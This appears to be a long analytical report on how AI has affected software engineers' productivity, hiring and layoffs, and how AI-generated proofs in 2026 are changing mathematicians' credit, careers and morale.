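In a survey of 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, the median estimate was that they created between 1.4 and 2 times as much value with AI, though METR (2026) warns that there are reasons to doubt a gain that large. METR explains that gains in value and speed can differ because AI changes which tasks people choose. Suppose an engineer uses AI to build a dashboard in two hours that would have taken 16 by hand. She worked eight times as fast, but if the dashboard was worth only three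 hours of her time, she would never have built it without AI, and she created only 1.5 times as much value.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), the newest experiment, gave everyone the same task, so nobody could hold back the work that AI does best. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training AI models run faster, using either Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or its older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The experiment had no group without AI. The task also suits AI unusually well, because success can be measured by timing the script.

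| Period | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | Tasks with and without AI | 19% more time | Tools now out of date |
| From August 2025, returning developers | Tasks with and without AI | 18% less time (range: 38% less to 9% more) | Developers held back tasks that suited AI |
| From August 2025, new developers | Tasks with and without AI | 4% less time (range: 15% less to 9% more) | Developers held back tasks that suited AI |
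| January 2026 | Time with AI against estimated time by hand | 1.5 to 13 times faster | Includes work people might not have done by hand |
| February–April 2026 | Workers' own estimates | 1.4 to 2 times the value | People misjudge their gains |
| Published November 2026 | Newer model against older model | 1.8 times faster | One task, and nobody worked without AI |

The measurements suggest that AI now speeds up many engineering tasks and that the speedup is growing. They do not support a single estimate of it for engineers in general.

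Evidence from the AI companies conflicts. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and that METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80 percent of the acceleration. Google's report, by contrast, finds no significant acceleration of AI research and development as a whole. The difference between the companies may be real, but outsiders can't check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Both estimates concern the progress of AI models, which depends on computing power and research ideas as well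 as on engineers' speed.

### Why faster coding has not brought much more software

Coding is a limited part of the work. If it takes up a share p of the time on a project and AI makes it s times as fast, then

speed-up of the whole project = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p/s).

Under Amdahl's law, which Amodei mentioned in his remark about the last 10 percent of a job, the gain from speeding up one task is limited by that task's share of the work. Dubach puts coding at 25 to 35 percent of software development. Doubling the speed of coding would then raise a team's output by 14 to 21 percent, and making coding ten times as fast would raise it by 29 to 46 percent.

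The formula assumes that the other work stays the same, but AI seems to have increased it. Fiona Chen and James Stratton, economists at Harvard, studied Jellyfish's records of more than 700 software firms before and after the firms introduced coding agents. Slashdot's *AI Coding Agents Generate More Code, But Not More Software* (2026) reports their results.

| After firms introduced coding agents | Change |
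|---|---|
| Lines of code | +30% |
| Commits | +20% |
| Pull requests | +23% |
| Time from submitting a pull request to merging it | +49% |
| Comments per pull request | +35% |
| Share of staff who review code | +14% |
| Rate of completing planned features and other tracked work | No significant change |

The share of pull requests on which reviewers asked for changes nearly doubled. There were 23 percent more pull requests and 35 percent more comments on each, so the total number of comments rose by about two thirds. Time to merge rose by 49 percent, but this includes waiting as well as reviewing, so reviewers did not necessarily work 49 percent longer on each change.

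AI can help a team write code faster without increasing how much it releases, because each change must also be reviewed. Suppose a team writes 20 changes a week and can review 20. If AI raises the number written to 25, the team still releases at most 20, and after ten weeks 50 changes are waiting for review. To release more, the company has to move engineers from writing to reviewing, make reviews faster, or accept less careful ones.

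In Jellyfish's own benchmark, engineers at the companies that used AI most merged 2.2 pull requests a week, against 1.12 at those that used it least. But this compares different companies at one time, and quick, well-run firms may both adopt AI sooner and merge more code. Chen and Stratton compared firms before and after adoption, which is better evidence, and found a much smaller rise in pull requests.

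Demirer and colleagues' study of GitHub developers found that the gains shrank similarly between code and finished software, but releases still rose by 30 percent. This was a larger increase than Chen and Stratton found for companies' planned work. Many GitHub projects are small and may need little review, which could explain the difference. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, reports that the researchers attribute the loss to steps that depend on people and expect better AI to ease it.

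It is unclear whether AI has made software less reliable. In a 2025 test by the security company Veracode, AI-generated code passed security checks only 55 percent of the time, though newer models have replaced those tested. Dubach notes that DORA, a research team at Google, linked AI adoption to faster delivery and less stable software. Yet Jellyfish reported that, in an early version of Chen and Stratton's study, code quality did not seem to be suffering. These findings are compatible if AI's first drafts contain more faults and reviewers catch most of them. That would also explain why reviewers request so many more changes.

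AI has also begun to review code. By March 2026, 80 percent of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data used some form of AI review, but AI wrote only 23 percent of the review comments. The Claude Code team has gone further. InfoQ describes one of its pull requests that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. If other companies come to trust such reviews, the review bottleneck could ease quickly.

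### Jobs and pay in total

The official count of 1.69 million American software developers dates from May 2025. Lemire (2026), in *The data does not show mass unemployment*, points out that developers made up a larger share of the population that year than in 2021 and that their average pay was slightly higher. Claude Code had been available for only three months by that May, so these figures are evidence about the years of chatbots and code suggestions and cannot show what effect agents had.

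A more recent official series measures employment in one industry, computer systems design and related services. *Good Night, and Good Luck* (Pallás, 2026) reports that employment there peaked at 2.48 million in March 2023 and had fallen 5 percent, to 2.36 million, by September 2026, which is still more than before the pandemic. The series is only a rough guide to engineers' jobs, because the industry employs fewer than a third of all developers and also employs salespeople and managers.

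Chen and Stratton found no significant change in employment that they could attribute to AI. Federal Reserve researchers, however, estimate that the number of software engineers kept growing after ChatGPT's release but grew about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After three years, that would leave roughly 9 percent fewer jobs than otherwise, a large effect that total employment alone would not reveal. The estimate depends on how fast the occupation would have grown without AI, which is hard to establish after the unusual boom of 2021.

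### Why the vacancy figures conflict

In October 2026, news reports described a recovery in software job listings. A month later, *State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) reported that demand for engineers had stalled for the first time since his reports began. Both can be right because they count different things.

| Data | What it counts | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indeed | Advertisements for software development jobs, in any industry | United States | Up 28% from May 2025 to October 2026 |
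| TrueUp | Open engineering posts at more than 9,000 technology companies | Worldwide | Up 2.5% in a year, and lower than in March 2026 |
| Live Data Technologies | Software engineers whom companies hired | United States | 113,000 in the year to April 2026, against a peak of 239,000 in 2022 |

The job-search website Indeed includes advertisements from banks, hospitals and manufacturers, while TrueUp covers only technology companies. Demand may therefore have grown mostly among American employers outside the technology industry, or shrunk among technology companies abroad. Indeed's rise also began near the bottom of a deep slump, and its listings remained about 27.5 percent below their pre-pandemic level. TrueUp's openings had already grown 29 percent in 2024 and 15 percent in 2025, so its slower growth follows a recovery that began earlier.

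Advertisements and hires can also move in opposite directions. Engineering openings in Rachitsky's data rose 44 percent from January 2024 while hiring fell 17 percent. He concludes that good engineers have become harder to find. Employers may also be advertising posts without filling them. Greenhouse, a recruiting software company, estimated that 18 to 22 percent of the postings on its platform were such "ghost jobs". Hiring also falls when fewer engineers change employers, because each move counts as a hire even though it adds nobody to the profession.

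The composition of the new demand is clearer than its size. Tech Times UK reports that senior roles made up 71 percent of the growth in Indeed's software listings between May 2025 and May 2026, while employment of the youngest developers fell. Jobs with AI in the title made up 37 percent of the growth, and some of these were also senior roles.

Openings for product managers, who decide what a software product should do, grew 56 percent from the start of 2023, against 43 percent for engineers. Product managers' share of hiring among the five main technology roles that Rachitsky tracks rose from 16 percent in 2021 to 21 percent. If lower coding costs make the choice of what to build more valuable, some of the benefit seems to be going to product managers rather than engineers.

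### Interest rates, overhiring and data centres

American software job listings peaked on 28 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT's release, at 2.3 times their pre-pandemic level. Two weeks later the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates, from 0.08 percent to 5.33 percent in about a year and a half. Pallás explains that software costs money now and brings in revenue later, so companies start fewer projects when borrowing is expensive. Many companies had also hired more engineers during the pandemic than they turned out to need.

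When ChatGPT was released, job listings had already fallen 39 percent from their peak, which was 53 percent of their total decline. ChatGPT and later AI tools could therefore have caused at most the other 47 percent, and they probably caused less, because interest rates kept rising well into 2023.

A change in tax law may also have hurt hiring. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. Congress reversed the rule in July 2025. Pallás found no serious study of the rule's effect on hiring, but the timing of the reversal makes the recovery harder to interpret too. Software listings rose while coding agents spread, which could mean that cheaper code created demand for engineers, but the reversal came in the same period and could also have contributed.

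AI can lead to job losses without doing engineers' work if companies cut engineers to help pay for data centres, the buildings that house AI computers. Pallás cites a plan by the four largest American cloud companies to invest about $733 billion in 2026, nearly three times the total annual pay of all American software developers. Tech Times UK has linked new job cuts at Amazon to the company's plan to spend $220 billion on AI, and has reported that Amazon wants former employees back for AI jobs. Nobody has published a good estimate of how many engineering jobs this spending has displaced.

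### Layoffs blamed on AI

Several companies announced large layoffs in 2026 that they or the press linked to AI. In June, Narayanan and Kapoor examined three of these layoffs and argued that they had other causes.

| Company | Cuts | The company's account | Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block (payments), February | 4,000 | AI allows "smaller and flatter teams" | Staff had more than tripled in the pandemic, and the company was under financial pressure |
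| Snap, April | About 1,000 | The chief executive mainly cited AI | An activist investor had demanded savings, and many cuts fell on one division |
| Intuit (accounting software), May | More than 3,000 | "None of it had to do with AI" | The cuts targeted layers of management and coordination |

Block's founder, Jack Dorsey, pointed to improvements in AI models in late 2025. A data scientist at the company disagreed publicly, writing that she had seen "very limited gains in productivity" although Block pressed everyone to use AI. She quit even though Block offered her a 75 percent raise to stay. One employee's view is weak evidence about a whole company, but other staff also told reporters that Dorsey overestimated what AI could do there.

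Snap had lost money in every full year since it went public in 2017. About 150 of the jobs it cut were in its augmented-reality division, and they covered a variety of roles. Narayanan and Kapoor reason that if automation had been the cause, Snap would have cut programmers across the company. Intuit announced its cuts alongside deals with Anthropic and OpenAI. Journalists linked the two, but its chief executive then denied the connection.

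The criticism is persuasive about these companies' finances, but AI may still have contributed to the cuts. A company that needs to save money may cut engineers rather than something else because it believes AI will let the remaining engineers cope. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 59 percent of American hiring managers admitted to emphasising AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes, because it sounds better than financial trouble. Companies' explanations are therefore poor evidence of whether AI was a cause.

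Companies that plan mass layoffs in New York State must notify the state, and since March 2025 the form has included a box to tick if AI or automation contributed. More than 160 companies filed in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026 only Nespresso had, for 46 workers, or 0.2 percent of the roughly 25,000 covered by all the notices. Employers may not want to tell a government that machines replaced their staff, so the true figure could be higher. The notices also don't cover companies that shrink by leaving posts unfilled.

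By contrast, in a survey of more than 1,000 executives worldwide, published by *Harvard Business Review* in January 2026, 21 percent said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and another 39 percent had made small or moderate ones. Only 2 percent had made large cuts because of AI they had put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor see this as a sign that executives believe exaggerated stories about AI. They may be right, but jobs cut because of a mistaken forecast are still lost, at least until the company hires again. The survey is consistent with Klein Teeselink's British results, in which exposed firms cut back whether or not they had adopted AI.

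Evidence from later in 2026 fits slower hiring better than mass dismissals. Job listings fell by around 70 percent from their peak, while employment in computer systems design fell by 5 percent. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, companies have reason to prefer slower hiring. Dismissing experienced engineers requires severance pay, hurts morale, and loses the knowledge that lets a company use AI well, while leaving a post empty avoids most of these losses. Consistent with this, Raymond and Dillon found that GitHub Copilot reduced technical hiring without changing technical headcount.

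### What engineers do now

Engineers write less code and spend more of their effort specifying changes, judging the results and taking responsibility for them. According to LeadDev, the job's primary skill is evaluating code rather than writing it. Indeed's economist Sneha Puri says businesses still rely on developers to supervise automated coding, refine products and help clients adopt new technology. Chen and Stratton describe two rival expectations, that AI would free engineers for creative work or that it would turn engineering into "warehouse work". They found no change in the size or complexity of the features engineers work on, which supports neither expectation.

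Narayanan and Kapoor also include understanding among the tasks that resist automation. In Wladawsky-Berger's summary, engineers need to know the code, the business and the systems around them before they can decide what to build or vouch for it. The Claude Code team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the product's code, which challenges part of this. One person rarely understood all of a large program in the past either, so engineers may still need deep knowledge of the parts they change. But if companies can safely maintain software that no employee understands, engineers will lose one of their best protections against automation.

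So far the evidence only partly fits the view that the remaining tasks gain in value, but it fits the other two views less well. Review has become a measurable bottleneck, companies have moved more people into it, and demand has shifted towards senior engineers. This evidence also fits Autor and Thompson's theory if coding was the routine part of the job. If coding was the expert part, the theory predicts lower pay and an influx of newcomers, but there is no visible sign of either.

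Pay is the weakest part of this evidence. The official figures stop in May 2025, and an average can rise without anyone getting a raise. Suppose a company has 70 senior engineers who earn $165,000 and 30 junior ones who earn $105,000. If the junior group shrinks to 24, average pay rises by nearly 2 percent. The growth in openings for product managers also suggests that engineers may not be the ones who benefit when deciding what to build becomes more important.

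It is still unclear whether partial automation is only a stage. METR reported in April 2026 that AI agents could already complete some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. But in November, METR (2026) judged it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, could fully automate AI research and development. The same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six leading models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. At Google DeepMind, about 12 percent of code changes need no human help. That share would have to rise a long way before companies could do without engineers. A rise to 50 percent would still leave engineers far fewer changes to steer, unless companies also made many more changes.

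## What has happened to mathematicians

Mathematicians have lost much more of their best-known task than engineers, who still steer most of the changes that AI makes to their code. In February 2026 the computer scientist Lance Fortnow wrote on his blog, Computational Complexity (2026), that AI was like an early-career graduate student, good at searching the literature, formalizing proofs and drafting papers. He quoted the Fields Medalist Martin Hairer, who thought mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had not seen a language model come up with a genuinely new idea. Nine months later AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, then the most famous open problem in mathematics. The effect on jobs is harder to see, partly because the first full hiring season since the summer's results is still under way.

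### What AI took over in 2026

The first task mathematicians handed to AI was searching the literature, and few minded. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, the graduate student Vasiliy Neckrasov says borrowing a tool from another field used to mean reading a 500-page textbook that might prove irrelevant. AI now points him to what he needs, which he is more motivated to read. The number theorist Ken Ono, who left academia for the AI company Axiom Math, told Physics Today (2026) in June that language models were "the most awesome librarians you could ever face", but asked whether anyone would want a librarian as their neurosurgeon.

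By then AI had also begun to settle questions that had defeated mathematicians for decades.

| Month in 2026 | Problem | Outcome | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Erdős unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points can lie exactly one unit apart | Disproved | An unreleased OpenAI model |
| July | Jacobian conjecture, about when certain systems of equations can be reversed | Disproved in higher dimensions | Anthropic's Claude Fable |
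| September | Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down | Solved | OpenAI's agents |
| October | 377 separate results | Released together | OpenAI's models |
| November | Riemann hypothesis, about how the prime numbers are distributed | Proved | Claude, working with a mathematician at Anthropic |

People contributed very different amounts to these results. About 10,000 agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). Torres (2026) relays in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that most of the October results came from a single prompt, whereas the Riemann hypothesis took months of repeated work in which an expert guided Claude.

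AI took over much of the checking too. In September, Anthropic published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The company's "Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2" (November 2026) reports that dozens of agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October, Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long. The company's "Formalizing the Enormous Theorem" (October 2026) reports that dozens of agents took 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Hardly anyone had read the whole human proof, so AI did checking that mathematicians had never been able to do thoroughly.

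### A proof that nobody yet understands

The Riemann hypothesis is the statement that all the important zeros of the zeta function, a formula that encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that, if this is true, mathematicians have the best possible limit on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

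Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean code. He published no ordinary paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. A day later the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They confirmed four things:

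- The formal statement in the library says what the Riemann hypothesis says. Number theorists had already vetted it.
- The code compiles without errors.
- The code proves that exact statement and not a similar one.
- Several independently written proof checkers accept it.

Only the first of these required mathematical judgement, and it concerned a few lines out of 17 million. People would have more to check in a new theory, where they would also have to decide whether each new definition captures the right idea.

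Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own checks and began to explain the proof. His guide, described in Rubinstein (2026), *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reached 265 pages within two days of the release. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in ordinary mathematical language but does not prove any of them outright. Rubinstein wrote it with the help of three AI systems, so AI is already speeding up explanation too.

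On the day Alpöge released his code, another mathematician published a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written for human readers. Readers using AI models reported problems with it within hours, according to Torres. Mathematicians could therefore read the draft but not trust it, and they could not read Alpöge's code, the argument they could trust.

Terence Tao, probably the most famous living mathematician, had warned of this in July at the International Congress of Mathematicians. He argued that the goals of mathematics used to support one another, because solving a hard problem also helped people understand the subject and brought together a community working on it. AI can now be used to pursue the solution to the detriment of the other goals.

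Proofs matter to mathematicians partly as a source of methods for other problems. Understanding AI recounts that William Thurston, early in his career, proved a string of dramatic theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers. He communicated the ideas less well than he proved the results, and other mathematicians left the field. A young mathematician quoted in DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) compares an AI proof to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound, the mathematician says, but someone who has never climbed through the valley cannot know why the bridge has to be there.

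Some AI results are easier to absorb. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was short enough for a tweet, and several leading mathematicians used a blog to work out together why the conjecture fails. "It's only a happy story," Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, said in Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*.

### Credit for being first

A research mathematician usually earns a doctorate, spends several years in temporary postdoctoral jobs and then competes for a tenure-track post, which can become permanent. *A Discrete-Time Model of the Academic Pipeline in Mathematical Sciences* (2026) identifies faculty posts as the tightest stage of this path in the United States. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) estimates that about 30 percent of people with a mathematics doctorate reach a permanent academic post. It counts those who later supervised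 doctoral students, which misses people with permanent posts who never supervise anyone. Most young mathematicians were therefore leaving academia even before AI could prove theorems.

Universities choose among mathematicians in what Etingof and Gerovitch call an "ownership culture", where the first person to prove a theorem gains a lasting claim to it, and that claim leads to citations, prizes and jobs. Scientific American reports that any one of the main AI results of early summer would have been enough to win a young mathematician a tenure-track job a few months earlier.

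Windows on Theory's *Math after AI* (2026) describes how mathematicians in sixteenth-century Italy won posts in equation-solving duels and so kept their formulas secret. Later generations rewarded publication, which made it safer to share ideas.

AI has brought back some of the secrecy. One respondent to a survey of young mathematicians, described by DeepTech, said their research group had shown a visitor a problem they had worked on for months, and everyone had agreed to work on it without AI. Days later the visitor emailed them a complete AI-generated proof. Other respondents said they had stopped discussing unfinished work at conferences or listing future directions at the end of their papers. The Navier–Stokes solution caused a similar dispute among established researchers. Live Science reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of using his method after hearing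 about his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that what machines now produce was always the residue of mathematical work rather than its product, and that the two were confused in the economics of the field long before AI. This may be right about what mathematicians value, but the residue was useful to universities as evidence of the ability they wanted to hire, because few people could produce it without that ability.

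### Why a paper is weaker evidence than before

When AI makes theorems easier to produce, a good mathematician can find it harder to get a job even if no university cuts a post. In a hypothetical example, 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are strong mathematicians. Before AI, 16 of the strong applicants and 8 of the others have an excellent paper. With AI, those numbers rise to 19 and 56.

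| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants with an excellent paper | 16 | 19 |
| Other applicants with an excellent paper | 8 | 56 |
| Chance that someone with such a paper is strong | 67% | 25% |

With AI, an applicant who has an excellent paper is only slightly more likely to be strong than the average applicant, whose chance is 20 percent. Not having one is a worse sign than before, so everyone has to produce papers for which they get almost no credit.

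Etingof and Gerovitch propose that universities rely much more on talks, interviews and long mathematical conversations. They would value a theorem proved with heavy AI help as highly as one proved without it, because they think committees should judge the mathematician, not the source of the theorem. Suppose 80 percent of strong applicants and 10 percent of the others do well in an interview. Before AI, the committee in the example would interview the 24 people with excellent papers, and 94 percent of those who did well would be strong. With AI, interviews still help, but the committee has to interview 75 people, about three times as many, and only 73 percent of those who do well are strong.

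A committee short of time may rely on the reputation of an applicant's university or supervisor. Etingof and Gerovitch want recommendation letters to be based on substantial personal contact, which would favour students who already work near well-known mathematicians. Emily Riehl, a mathematician who spoke at the congress, observed that access to the best AI models went mainly to well-connected mathematicians, most of them men. Scientific American reports that she fears AI could restore an "old boy's club".

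*Hostages* (2026) argues that mathematicians should return to judging work by its quality rather than its quantity, now that papers and books are so easy to write. But judging quality takes experts' time, and the same paper considers it unfeasible to referee AI-written papers without AI. Some results now skip refereeing. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes how Alpöge announced one in a post on X made up of 24,000 plus and minus signs. They described a set of perpendicular directions in 668 dimensions, and anyone with a computer could check them. Such a post can establish that a result is true, but it doesn't show who understands it.

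### What young mathematicians expect

The best available evidence on morale is a survey that three doctoral students at MIT published on 29 October 2026. They received answers from 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States. *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will* (Romero, 2026) and *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (Radar Digital, 2026) give the main results.

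| Subject of the question | More negative answer | More positive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Staying in academic mathematics | 69.9% less likely | 9% more likely |
| Getting a tenure-track job | 76.3% expect it to be harder | 6.9% expect it to be easier |
| Motivation for research | 77% less motivated | 10% more motivated |
| Using AI for research | 54.8% dislike it | 31% like it |

The figures on jobs and on using AI exclude people who skipped those questions. The survey paper warns that its respondents, who volunteered, do not represent all young mathematicians. If worried people were three times as likely as others to take part, a true share of 44 percent would appear as 70 percent in the results. Even then, a large minority would be losing confidence in an academic career.

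The survey asked whether the probability of "continuing in academic math after your PhD/postdoc" had risen or fallen "over the last couple of months", so those counted as less likely to stay could include both someone whose estimate fell from 90 to 85 percent and someone who had decided to leave. Radar Digital reports that 81 percent had considered changing their plans because of AI, but fewer than one in ten had decided to do so.

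AI may not be the only reason for the gloom, since the question about staying did not ask for a cause. *Before the Exodus?* (Azoulay, Sadun and Scur, 2026) surveyed 916 young biomedical scientists soon after the American government began to disrupt research funding in early 2025. The share likely to remain in academia had fallen by 22 percentage points in six months, to barely half. American mathematicians have faced funding cuts too, but the MIT survey covers a much shorter period, when the news about AI and mathematics was unusually dramatic. It ended before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

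Many respondents use AI despite disliking it. Among those who described how they use it, 85 percent use it to search the literature, 68 percent to look for errors and 54 percent to prove specific results, but only 13 percent have had it write complete proofs. DeepTech reports that about 17 percent of all respondents spend $200 a month on the top ChatGPT subscription, and that many of them pay for it from modest stipends because they fear falling behind. The subscription gives nobody an advantage if everyone competing for the same number of posts buys the same help.

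There is much less evidence on hiring. Deadlines for posts and doctoral places starting in 2027 began only this autumn, so the effects of the summer's results will appear in next year's figures at the earliest. Graduate programmes had already begun to shrink for other reasons. According to Boston Review, cuts to American programmes mean 200 fewer mathematics doctorates in a year. Vakil told Scientific American that programmes were accepting fewer students amid funding cuts and fewer visas for foreign students. He fears that talk of AI replacing mathematicians will become another excuse for cuts.

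That fear has some basis. Understanding AI describes a White House report that argued for moving money away from "legacy" research institutions and used AI in mathematics as a case study. If the number of mathematics posts falls next year, the cause could be officials' beliefs about AI, budget cuts that would have happened anyway, or AI doing the work. Job counts alone will not be enough to tell these causes apart.

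### How a machine can devalue work it does not do

A machine can make a job worse without replacing the person in it. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value both producing something useful and knowing that the result depends on them. A credible machine alternative weakens that knowledge even if the employer keeps the worker. The employer has to pay more to make up for the lost meaning if wages adjust fully, but the worker bears some of the loss if they adjust only partly.

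Suppose a mathematician could earn $130,000 a year in industry but accepts $90,000 from a university because she values being needed for her research at $40,000 a year. A company then publicly demonstrates that its machine could do the research just as well, and she now values being needed at only $15,000 a year.

| Each year | Before the demonstration | After the demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Value to her of being needed | $40,000 | $15,000 |
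| Salary that keeps her at the university | $90,000 | $115,000 |
| Licence for the machine | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Cheaper choice for the university | The mathematician | The machine |

The demonstration created demand for the machine by making the mathematician more expensive to keep, even though the machine had not improved or become cheaper. Gans therefore finds that a developer may profit from showing off a machine before licensing it. The result can be wasteful. If the machine costs $95,000 a year to run, the developer earns $5,000, while the university pays $10,000 more than before and the mathematician is no better off in industry. Gans calls the cause a "meaning externality", a harm to the meaning of other people's work that the developer does not pay for. He distinguishes the machine's quality, which improves output, from publicity, which on its own only weakens human work.

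University salaries usually follow fixed scales, so mathematicians would probably bear much of the loss. The survey fits this part of the model. Radar Digital reports that 76.5 percent of those who answered would be unhappy if AI solved a problem they had worked on, although the solution would be just as useful to everyone else. Dora Woodruff, who co-wrote the survey, said that a young colleague had described feeling useless.

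There is less evidence for the developer's motive. Scientific American reports that AI companies hope success in mathematics will persuade investors that they are on the way to superintelligence. Universities are a small source of money by comparison, and DeepTech reports that OpenAI plans to give up to 200,000 researchers free access. Some of those researchers could become paying customers later, but companies would have reason to publicise these proofs even if no mathematics department bought a licence. The harm to mathematicians may be a side effect of advertising to investors. Naomi Sweeting, a mathematician at MIT, complained that companies use her field as "fodder for press releases".

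The size of the harm depends on why people do mathematics. Someone who wants to be the first to know a truth loses a lot when a machine finds it first, while someone who enjoys working an idea out may lose less, as chess players still enjoy a game that computers play better. When the MIT students asked why people had chosen mathematics, the most common answers were understanding a field deeply and creating or appreciating beauty, with solving problems third. The first two motives offer only partial protection, though, because mathematicians have usually come to understand a field by solving its problems.

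### What mathematicians think will be left

After the Navier–Stokes announcement, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he no longer expected to prove any theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it" (Quanta Magazine, *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). Two days after the announcement, Ono told about 150 students and researchers at Berkeley that they might be graduating into a profession that "might not even exist", and they reacted angrily. Ono works for a company that sells AI mathematics, but his view had also changed considerably in the three months since he compared language models to librarians.

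Jacob Tsimerman and Yu Deng won Fields Medals in July and disagreed about the future at the same press conference. Deng expects mathematicians to supply new theories and frameworks while AI fills in technical details. He said that as AI improves, mathematicians will "redefine what are technical details", which they did successfully when computers took over long calculations. Tsimerman, who announced that he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety at OpenAI, told Understanding AI that people had made the same argument first about competition problems and then about research. Deng's argument holds only if there is some part of mathematics that AI cannot do, and the results since July have made that part smaller. Whether AI can build a theory that mathematicians want to adopt is a better test of his view than another solved problem.

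Etingof and Gerovitch think that mathematicians should turn from producing theorems to understanding, judgement and communication, and that it may be healthy for people to stop fighting over credit. Their argument does not depend on there being things AI cannot do. Buckmaster took a similar position at a panel at MIT in November. Chu (2026), in *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*, quotes him as saying, "For math to be important, it has to have human understanding." Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and guides who can explain them. He argues that mathematicians would rush in to ask questions, and that their work would be far from done.

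Tao wants mathematicians to use AI but to set their own rules for it rather than leave that to companies. Others want to keep AI out of mathematics. Michael Harris of Columbia University has argued for collective resistance, like that of screenwriters and graphic artists. A screenwriters' strike can stop studios from working, but AI companies can go on proving theorems without mathematicians' cooperation. A boycott would therefore do more to preserve human mathematics within universities than to slow AI's progress in the field.

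Younger mathematicians have more to lose from a shift to explaining proofs than the professors who recommend it. DeepTech reports that more than half of the MIT survey's respondents would rather leave the profession if research consisted only of digesting AI proofs. Some also doubted that anyone would pay large numbers of young people for that work. Sweeting described a "class divide" between enthusiasts at the top of the profession and a larger group with less job security.

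### Whether the remaining work can support as many posts

Understanding AI results offers mathematicians plenty of work. Suppose that a mathematician needs three months to absorb one result and explain it clearly to others. If OpenAI released 377 results every month, this work would occupy about 1,100 people full time, equal to a little over 2 percent of the number of American university teachers of mathematics. Proofs like that of the Riemann hypothesis would take far longer, while many routine results would not be worth three months of work.

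Funding is the harder problem, because hiring committees can count theorems more easily than they can measure gains in understanding. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2026) argues that universities ending their support for the slow work of absorbing new results is a greater danger than replacement by AI. In October the Simons Foundation, a charity that funds mathematics, announced a $15 million programme with OpenAI and Anthropic, partly to check AI-assisted results. DeepTech quotes a mathematician's estimate that the money would pay for only a few dozen two-year postdocs.

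AI also does some of the new work from the start. Etingof and Gerovitch suggest that mathematicians could use AI for a "big cleanup" of errors and gaps in the literature. Axiom Math's agents have already done much of this cleanup for 15,000 pages in less than a month. Such a task creates few jobs for people, as in Growiec's model.

Choosing problems may be the skill that gains most in value. Shing-Tung Yau, another Fields medallist, told DeepTech's readers that a taste for worthwhile questions would become the hardest human ability to replace. But a mathematician with good taste can now use many machines to work on many questions. One survey respondent compared $40,000 a year for a postdoc with $2,000 of computing for a professor, and thought that university managers would choose the computing. The comparison leaves out the teaching that many postdocs do, but it shows how a scarce skill can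 become more valuable while fewer people are paid to use it.

Etingof and Gerovitch give another argument that does not depend on mathematicians' output. They compare mathematicians to a fire department, which a town pays for because it may need one and cannot train one during a fire. Mathematical expertise takes years to acquire and fades without practice, so society should keep a reserve of it. This is a good reason to pay people for mathematics that machines could do faster, but like their other arguments, it does not establish how many people to pay.

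Teaching can support the most jobs. The mathematician Geordie Williamson finds it "very difficult to believe" that teaching positions will drop significantly, while Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University expects fewer jobs and a collapse of the current system. Both could be right if universities keep the teaching but cut the research that mathematicians do alongside it.

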